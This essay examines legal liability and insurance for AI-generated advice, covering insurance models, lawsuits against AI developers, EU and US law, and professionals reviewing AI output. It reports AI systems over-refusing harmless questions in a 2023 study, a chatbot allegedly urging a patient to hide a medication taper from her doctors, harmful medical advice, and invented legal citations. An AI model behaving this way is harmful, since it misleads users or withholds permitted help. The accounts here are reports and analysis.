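| Clients miss most errors | 40% | $16,700 |
| Half cannot prove causation | 20% | $33,300 |
| She may be bankrupt | 14% | $47,600 |
| She pays five years later | 9.5% | $70,000 |

The adviser can never owe more than the $50,000 that the error costs, so with all four problems present she skips the check no matter how rich she is. With any one of them alone, a rich adviser would still have had enough reason to check.

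Courts could raise damages for the errors clients catch to make up for the ones they miss. If one in five of an adviser's errors led to payment, damages of $250,000 for a $50,000 error would make her expected payment equal to her clients' expected loss. But she would need $250,000 to pay them, and raising damages would not further deter an adviser who could not pay even $50,000.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

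A legislature could require advisers to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that such a rule keeps out the people with the least reason to be careful, but also some who would do more good than harm. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause $2 million of damage but has an expected damage of only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude an owner who has less than that, even one who would gladly pay $100,000 for the right to operate. In the 2005 model, the best minimum is always lower than the harm that could occur.

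Compulsory insurance makes people with modest assets pay for more of the risk they create. Shavell considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, his premium is $5,000, so he thinks harder about whether the activity is worthwhile. If the insurer can see how careful he is, a precaution that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers his premium by $500. Without insurance, the same precaution would save him only $100.

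Compulsory insurance can lead to more errors when the insurer cannot see how careful the adviser is. Suppose the tax adviser has $20,000 and a 50% chance of having to pay for an error. Without insurance, the check saves her $300 on average, so she makes it. Then suppose the law requires her to insure against the full $50,000. An insurer that can verify the check would charge her $250 if she makes it and $1,000 if she doesn't, so she would still make it. An insurer that cannot verify it has to charge the same premium either way. She then loses nothing by skipping the check, so she stops making it, and the number of errors quadruples.

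The insurer could make her pay the first $15,000 of any claim. The check would then save her $225 on average, which makes it worthwhile again, but this works only because she has $15,000 to lose, and an adviser with $5,000 would still skip the check.

Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance works better than minimum asset requirements when insurers can observe how much care policyholders take, but may work worse when they cannot. American malpractice insurance is often closer to the latter, since a doctor's premium typically does not depend on her own record. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because officials feared that it would weaken deterrence.

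### Charging someone richer, and charging for near misses

The law can also extend liability to a richer party connected to the adviser, such as an employer, a parent company or a lender. Shavell finds that this tends to improve care if the richer party can observe how the adviser works, because it will then insist on precautions. If it cannot, it faces much the same difficulty as an insurer. The richer party may also respond by keeping less money in its business, leaving less for victims to claim.

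None of these remedies works well for a disaster that would ruin every company involved. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe. Suppose a type of failure usually does $1 million of damage but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion. A company with only $10 billion to lose will ignore the other $90 billion. If courts add 0.001 × $90 billion, or about $90 million, to the damages in each minor case, the company has a reason to care about the whole risk while it is still solvent.

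Near-miss damages depend on someone's estimate of how close the disaster was, and a company might dispute any figure. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional, and this one would be 90 times those damages. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. And if a chatbot recommends a fatal dose but a pharmacist spots the mistake, there may be no injured patient who can sue.

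### What bonds did in the Texas oilfields

The oil and gas industry provides the best measurements of what happens when judgment-proof companies have to put money at risk. A driller is supposed to plug a well with cement once it runs dry, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. But a small driller can go bankrupt instead and leave the state with an "orphan" well that may leak methane or pollute groundwater.

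In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, which the state could use if the driller failed to meet its obligations. Most firms could buy a bond instead of depositing cash. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that sellers priced the bonds according to each driller's finances and safety record. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month assigned by the state. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to compare firms that already had bonds with firms that did not.

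Many of the smallest firms left the industry, according to figures in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, in which each year runs from March to February.

| Firms that left the industry | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by about 5%. Among small firms that left, the number of orphan wells per site fell by about two-thirds. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably, fell by 69%. The blowout figure is less certain because it comes from comparing state totals before and after the law. It drops to 51% when Boomhower uses neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

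Much of this improvement came about because the drillers with the worst records left and larger firms with better records took over most of their production. Bonds may work the same way among advisers, removing careless ones without making the rest more careful.

The bonds did not solve the problem for good. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells in Texas. One reason may be that the bonds are too small. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* compares bonds worth about $2,500 a well with plugging costs of $20,000 to $40,000. A driller with 100 dry wells could lose $250,000 by walking away or spend at least $2 million plugging them.

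Larger companies can also transfer their liabilities to smaller ones that may be unable to pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-earning wells were especially likely to be sold to firms with lower revenues. After the sale, the wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly shift liability by licensing a risky medical chatbot to a tiny company, unless the law kept the developer liable too.

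### Small companies selling AI advice

A judgment-proof start-up can leave much larger losses unpaid than a tax adviser can. Suppose it has $2 million, and a flaw in its legal chatbot makes 3,000 users miss the deadline for claims worth $5,000 each. It would owe them $15 million. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, note that young companies with few assets can serve thousands of users, so they have little reason to worry about losses of this size. Their users often cannot afford a lawyer, but would need one to prove that the software caused their loss.

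Users may have to pay for an AI system's mistakes. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man representing himself to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal costs because his brief cited invented cases. He said he had hired an online consultant and had not known the consultant would use AI.

Amir and colleagues propose insurance with premiums that depend on how well the AI system performs. This would be easier to arrange for AI systems than for human advisers, because an insurer cannot watch a tax adviser work but could test a tax or medical chatbot on 10,000 invented cases every week. The insurer would have to keep changing the cases, since the company might otherwise train its system to pass the test. It would also need to see how the system handles real users who leave out important facts.

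Even a well-understood risk can be hard to insure if the losses would all come at once. Suppose an insurer covers 3,000 lawyers, each with a separate 1% chance of a $5,000 claim this year. It expects about 30 claims, costing $150,000, and will hardly ever see more than 50. If 3,000 clients instead rely on one AI system that has a 1% chance of misleading all of them, and each client would claim $5,000, the expected cost is still $150,000, but the insurer needs $15 million available in case that happens.

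Insurance also does nothing for a user who has signed away her right to claim, since a liability policy pays only what its holder legally owes. Amir and colleagues found broad waivers in the terms of many AI legal services. A law that required insurance but allowed such waivers would mostly protect the insurer.

### The nuclear precedent

A nuclear accident can cost more than any electricity company owns. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American operators to buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all the country's operators share the excess, up to about $166 million for each reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The Act caps their liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what else to do for victims.

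Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar system for events in which an advanced AI system causes a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable up to a fixed limit, even if it had not been careless, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that without a limit the premiums would be unaffordable. The limit is less generous to developers than it sounds, because bankruptcy already limits what they can pay, and the legal limit could be much higher than their assets.

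Trout also expects insurers to make developers safer. The company that insures nuclear operators against claims from the public has no competitors, so it can pay for inspections and safety research without worrying that a rival will use the results. Another nuclear insurer, which the operators own, requires them to join an industry safety body. That body once warned a power company about safety problems. When the company did not act, the body took its warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two senior executives lost their jobs.

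The nuclear record is encouraging, but a federal regulator inspects the same plants, so it is unclear how much insurance contributed. Nuclear plants are also few and change slowly, whereas a developer may release several new models in a year. Bad advice is seldom a catastrophe in Trout's sense. His system would apply if a model helped someone build a biological weapon, but not if it gave a thousand people poor pension advice.

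In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks more generally when insurers reduce harm. Insurance weakens the policyholder's reason to take care, so the insurer must offset this with inspections, conditions or prices that reward safety. He finds the most room for improvement where companies are judgment-proof, overconfident or racing each other, and where accidents are catastrophic and hurt people who are not customers. He finds much less for small risks and faulty products.

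For AI, Trout therefore prefers compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes and applies only to a few major developers. He wants one specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. He would not let a developer rely on an insurer that it alone owned, because nobody independent would then judge the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

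### What insurers have offered

Insurers have been cautious about AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of policy that would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies from January 2026. Berkley's exclusion matters more to advisers because it extends to professional liability policies. An accountant whose policy included it could lose her cover for a mistake that arose partly from using a chatbot.

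Others have started to sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, to cover losses when AI systems perform worse than expected. According to the *Financial Times*, a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% might lead to a payout, but a single mistake would not. This protects the business using the chatbot against a decline in quality, but a patient who receives one of the expected 5% of wrong answers could still go without compensation.

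The largest developers' insurance looks small compared with what they might owe. The same newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. If bad advice cost clients $200,000 each, $300 million would compensate 1,500 clients.

### The case against compulsory cover

Most bad AI advice harms the person who asked for it, which weakens the case for compulsory insurance. Shavell argues that requiring insurance tends to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers. If customers know the risk, they will pay more for a safer service, and the firm will have a reason to provide one. But people who ask a chatbot for legal advice often cannot judge its quality even afterwards, so Shavell's argument is weaker for a service that drafts wills than for a recipe app.

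Compulsory cover can also shut down useful services. A tenants' charity might run a free chatbot that helps 5,000 people a year. If the advice is worth $100 to each person and causes each an expected $4 of harm, it does far more good than harm. Insurance would cost at least $20,000 a year, and the charity may not have that much because it doesn't charge its users.

Insurance may also be an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites a survey in which American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers. Insurers also do not always make their customers safer. Trout describes research in which some insurers charged too little to win business, while others encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information that might help someone sue. A government that relied on insurers might also put off writing its own safety rules.

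These objections are weakest for a company with few assets that charges for legal or medical advice, if insurers can test its system and the law stops it from disclaiming liability. For free or low-stakes services, a government could instead require a plain warning that nobody will pay for mistakes. Germany required financial advisers to explain how they were paid, and the rule had no noticeable effect, which suggests that many users would ignore such a warning.

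## Making developers and deployers pay for AI advice

It is often unclear whether anyone is legally liable for bad AI advice. A client who wants compensation depends on the loss being passed on to the developer or the deployer, which may never happen.

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a sore knee. He asks the chatbot on his pharmacy's website whether he can take ibuprofen, and it says yes. The combination can cause serious bleeding. He spends nine days in hospital and loses $80,000 in bills and wages. The pharmacy built its chatbot on a model it rents from a developer.

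### The company that offered the chatbot

The patient's simplest claim is against the pharmacy, because the answer appeared on its website under its name. Jake Moffatt won a claim of this kind against Air Canada in 2024. After his grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, and it refused to refund the difference.

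British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly given him wrong information, and that he had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that its website gave the correct rule on another page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

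Moffatt's claim was unusually easy to prove because he had kept a screenshot and the chatbot's answer clearly contradicted Air Canada's own fare rule. The pharmacy, by contrast, might show that its chatbot had correctly answered 4,990 of 5,000 test questions about medicines. A court would then have to decide whether the pharmacy had taken reasonable care, and it would have no established standard like the one for pharmacists.

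### The company that trained the model

The pharmacy chose the chatbot's instructions, but only the developer can retrain the model. If the patient sues the developer for negligence, he has to prove that the developer was careless. A product liability claim would suit him better. In California, he could win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or he could show that its design caused his injury, and the manufacturer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

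These rules apply only to products, and courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI makes the same argument in its defence to 41 lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Its lawyers describe ChatGPT as a changing online service rather than a static, tangible product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

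American courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. Two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be similar to the charts. The answer about warfarin is like a book in that the patient read it and decided what to do, but it was written by software that a company designed.

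*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to settling whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company replied that its chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* treats her decision as answering the product question, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for defendants, describes it as still open. They differ because Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold, at that early stage,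 that the output was speech. The parties settled before she ruled on the merits.

Her distinction creates a problem for anyone injured by advice. "You can take ibuprofen" is an expression within the app, so an injured patient's lawyer would look for a fault in the app's design. The lawyer might argue that the chatbot should have asked about the patient's other medicines or checked a database of drug interactions.

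Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project also stressed that Conway had kept Google and Character.AI's founders in the case. Garcia had alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help. If courts accept such claims, a person harmed by a developer that cannot pay a judgment may be able to collect from a richer company that supported it.

Negligence may be the easier route because it does not depend on calling the chatbot a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Both kinds of claim work less well for bad financial advice, because product liability generally covers injuries to people and property, and courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. A federal judge dismissed gambling-addiction claims against DraftKings because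 New York's product liability law requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq.

### What the user did with the answer

Even if the answer was wrong and the chatbot was defective, the patient has to prove that they caused his injury. He must show that he would not have taken ibuprofen anyway, and that the ibuprofen contributed to the bleeding, which warfarin can cause on its own.

Causation will matter in several lawsuits over health advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports allegations that dangerous advice led a man to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Like the smoker with the missed shadow, he will have to show that earlier treatment would have helped.

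The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for cutting her seizure medicine to zero over about 25 days and urged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the medical examiner recorded her death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. People sometimes die this way while taking their medicine as prescribed, so her parents rely on their claim that the level of medicine in her body was one-fifth of the therapeutic minimum.

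The mother and stepfather of Sam Nelson, who was 19, allege that ChatGPT recommended Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal supplement with opioid-like effects, without warning him that the combination could kill. OpenAI told Scripps News that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss substance abuse and gave the advice only after further prompts. That account helps OpenAI show that it had a safeguard, but the family can also use it to argue that the safeguard was weak.

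A company can also blame the user. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself, and his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed his "misuse" of the product. The company pointed out that its terms forbade users to seek advice about suicide, and that he had told ChatGPT he'd had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. California reduces damages by the claimant's share of the blame. If a jury found the warfarin patient 40% responsible for ignoring the leaflet in the ibuprofen box, he would receive $48,000 instead of $80,000.

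OpenAI has also used its lack of a licence as a defence. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits that it should not have to meet that standard. Wan's parents, by contrast, allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

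### What the contract takes away

Someone who uses a developer's own chatbot usually has to accept the developer's terms. OpenAI's terms for individual users have limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 for an $80,000 injury.

Courts do not always enforce such limits. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that a hospital could not make treatment conditional on patients giving up their right to sue for negligence. A lawyer could argue that a health chatbot is similar, but people can ignore a free app much more easily than they can refuse the only hospital that will admit them. Minors can often cancel their contracts, which weakens any limit on claims like the Raines'.

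A warning can also defeat a claim even if it doesn't limit damages. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled against him in 2025. One reason was that ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors, and the journalist had not believed the accusation. The warfarin patient did believe the answer, so a general warning should count for less in his case.

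A contract between the pharmacy and the developer can move the loss again. The developer may require an indemnity, which is a promise by the pharmacy to cover claims arising from its use of the model. The developer may also cap its own liability to the pharmacy at a year's fees. Suppose the pharmacy pays $60,000 a year for the model and owes five patients a total of $400,000. Under the cap, it could recover at most $60,000 from the developer, and nothing if it had agreed to the indemnity. The contract does not bind the patients, who can still sue the developer. But if they win, the developer can use the indemnity to make the pharmacy pay, even though the pharmacy cannot retrain the model.

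### Where the cases stand

Most of the claims are still allegations, and American judges have decided little about when AI companies are liable for advice. The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Case | Main allegation | What has happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Chatbot gave the wrong refund rule | Tribunal found the airline liable |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Judge let most claims continue; parties settled |
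| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT helped a 16-year-old plan his suicide | No decision on the merits |
| Nelson and Wan families v. OpenAI | ChatGPT gave fatal advice about drugs or medicine | No decision on the merits |
| Florida v. OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's dangers | Federal judge returned the case to state court |

The Raines' lawsuit is now part of a coordinated group of cases in San Francisco, which the Superior Court of California (2026) approved over the Raines' opposition. The group grew from twelve cases to 33 by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman can decide shared questions once, including whether ChatGPT is a product, but each family must still prove what caused its own loss.

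Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, filed in June 2026, does not depend on proving one user's injury. The state accuses them of hiding dangers from the public (Jacobs, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman in test of who is liable*). Florida's consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so even small deceptions could become expensive when millions of people use the product. In September the state asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. It also wants to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's accuracy (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models.

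Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states also dispute OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable, citing examples such as dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. For a user who lost $300 through a tax error, a state's lawsuit may be the only realistic one.

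### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The warfarin patient would still have to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but a court could order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume it once the patient had shown that it was likely. The company could not use its terms of service to limit what it owed him.

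The directive may still not cover the advice itself, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column should have told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five minutes, but the paper printed "hours". A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held, under the older directive, that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare a chatbot's wrong answer to the column, while the patient would argue that the answer came from defective software.

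The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, could have helped people with other kinds of loss by making evidence easier to obtain and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who cannot use product liability still depend on national law.

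### American laws and bills

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that Rivers found remarkable, but companies can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. AB 316 would therefore not bar OpenAI's main arguments in the Raine case.

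Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let private organisations approved by the state certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Such a certificate rewards care before anyone gets hurt, but only if the issuer is hard to fool and does not compete for developers by being lenient.

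One bill in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from liability when a professional such as a doctor uses their system to serve a client. The developer would have to publish information about the model and its limits, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them.

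A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. One patient's bleeding would fall well below the bill's threshold, so it would do little to change what developers stand to lose when everyday advice is wrong. But it would weaken liability for the rare disasters that Weil's extra damages are meant to prevent.

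### What companies have changed

OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If a wrong answer caused an $80,000 injury to one in a million of them, that would be 300 injuries and $24 million of harm a week, or about $1.25 billion a year. If 5% of victims made a claim and half of those claims succeeded, the company would pay about $31 million a year. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and prevented half the injuries would spare users about $620 million of harm a year but save the company less than $16 million. Liability alone would justify the safeguard only if the company paid for at least 16% of the harm.

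Companies have nevertheless made changes after deaths and lawsuits. Thubron reports that after the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed some other mental-health restrictions a month later. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Wan and Nelson cases, from its consumer app in February 2026. It told Scripps News that newer safeguards recognise some dangerous requests and direct users to professional help instead of giving detailed advice.

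It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because bad publicity and pressure from regulators came at the same time, and companies also retire old models when better ones are ready. A company's description of its new safeguards also doesn't show that people are now harmed less. Sam Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, pointed out that OpenAI had also called GPT-4o safe.

### Refusing, disclaiming and looking away

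A company can reduce its liability by having its AI refuse to answer questions instead of giving better advice, much as a doctor can turn away risky patients. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested how often models refuse, using 250 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6%. Newer models may do better, and the companies were probably more worried about bad publicity than lawsuits, but the results show that models can learn to refuse much more than they need to.

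Wan's parents point out that OpenAI already forbids ChatGPT to reproduce copyrighted text, whatever the user asks, and argue that advice about prescriptions should have had an equally firm limit. Such a rule might have saved their daughter. It would also stop a chatbot from warning a man on warfarin about ibuprofen. If he then took ibuprofen, he would probably have no claim against the company, because it had given him no advice.

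Companies have relied on warnings less than one might expect, given that a warning costs them less than a refusal. Sonali Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that about 1% of AI answers to medical questions carried a medical disclaimer, down from 26% in 2022. Even after the Raines sued, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, while stressing that the service does not replace professional care.

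Lawsuits can also give companies a reason not to look for danger. OpenAI's safety system flagged the account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and the company closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that two employees had considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI replied that the case fell below its threshold for contacting them. A company that never reviewed conversations would not have had to explain such a recommendation. Courts could remove this advantage by requiring companies to monitor risky conversations, but users would lose some privacy.

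Some people expect liability to improve advice and others expect it to make advice disappear, and both can be right. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about combining medicines. The answers are worth an average of $20 each, or $2 million in total, but ten people suffer harm of $50,000 each. Answering therefore does $1.5 million more good than harm. The company earns 5 cents an answer, or $5,000 in total, and it can spend $1,000 on a check that prevents half the harm.

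| Share of harm the company pays for | Profit without the check | Profit with the check | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,500 | $3,750 | Answer without checking |
| 1.5% | −$2,500 | $250 | Check, then answer |
| 10% | −$45,000 | −$21,000 | Refuse to answer |

In the last row, the company refuses because it would pay for some of the harm but keep very little of the benefit. It would tolerate more liability if refusals drove away paying subscribers. The judges in the mushroom case had a similar worry about authors, warning that liability without fault could seriously inhibit people from sharing ideas.

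A negligence rule could keep useful advice available in this example. If courts treated the check as reasonable care, a company that made it would owe nothing for the remaining errors and would earn $4,000 by answering. The law professor Ryan Abbott has argued for judging AI systems by negligence instead of strict liability once they are safer than people, partly to encourage their use. But a negligence rule works only if courts can tell which precautions are reasonable. The five people who still came to harm would also bear the $250,000 themselves.

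## Professionals who answer for AI advice

Someone who gets AI advice through a lawyer or doctor has a protection that a chatbot's user lacks, because a licensed professional is answerable for the advice. A lawyer who signs a brief that software drafted is responsible for it much as if she had written every word. Unlike the AI system, she has something to lose if the brief is wrong. Whether this improves the advice depends on how carefully she checks it before signing.

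### When a signature protects the client

Suppose an accountant's software prepares 1,000 tax returns a year, and 40 of them contain a serious error. If she spends 20 minutes checking each return, she catches 30 of the errors and ten clients suffer. If she has only two minutes for each, she catches four and 36 clients suffer. Clients can't tell from her signature how long she spent, and they can sue her in either case.

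To catch the software's errors, a tax preparer needs the skill to recognise them and some information from outside the software, such as the client's receipts. She also needs enough time, which someone has to pay for. The threat of a lawsuit might persuade her to take on fewer returns, but not if her employer sets the number.

Careful review can also cost more than the advice is worth. Amir and colleagues imagine a passenger whose airline owes him $50. A lawyer's advice would cost $500, so he has little reason to pursue the claim. He might pay $10 for an AI system's help, but if the law required a lawyer to check the system's work, the price would rise and he would probably drop the claim.

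The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote in 2019 that a person who is responsible for an automated system but has little control over it can become a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that people focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid too little attention to how automation had left them unprepared to take over.

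A hospital could put a radiologist in the same position by asking her to approve 200 AI-read scans in a shift. If she misses a tumour, the patient can sue her and may well receive compensation. But she cannot retrain the software or slow the work down, and the companies that can do these things may lose nothing.

### How often reviewers miss AI errors

Doctors who review AI drafts miss many of the mistakes. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages in a simulation, using replies drafted by AI. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

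Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

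Experience helped, but even the best group followed the software's wrong advice more often than not. Nobody in either experiment could lose a licence, so doctors might check more carefully in practice, but they would also see far fewer errors. If an AI system makes one serious mistake in every 500 cases and a doctor reviews 30 cases a day, she will see one about every 17 working days. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare, so a more accurate system can make each remaining error harder to catch.

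### Fines for invented citations

Lawyers' citations of nonexistent cases are a useful test of whether having something to lose makes professionals check AI output. Anyone with a legal database can look up a case in minutes, and a lawyer who cites a fake one is unusually likely to be caught, because the opposing lawyer has every reason to look.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that it had made up. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He punished them largely because they had refused to admit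 the mistake.

The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that hope naive. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 129 cases in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a legal software company, reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States.

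This growth does not prove that sanctions have failed, because more people now use AI to write court papers and judges know what to look for. The database also includes people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. To find out whether fines deter lawyers, researchers would need to know how many AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, but the database includes only those that courts noticed.

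Some judges have concluded that fines are too weak. In 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many similar cases.

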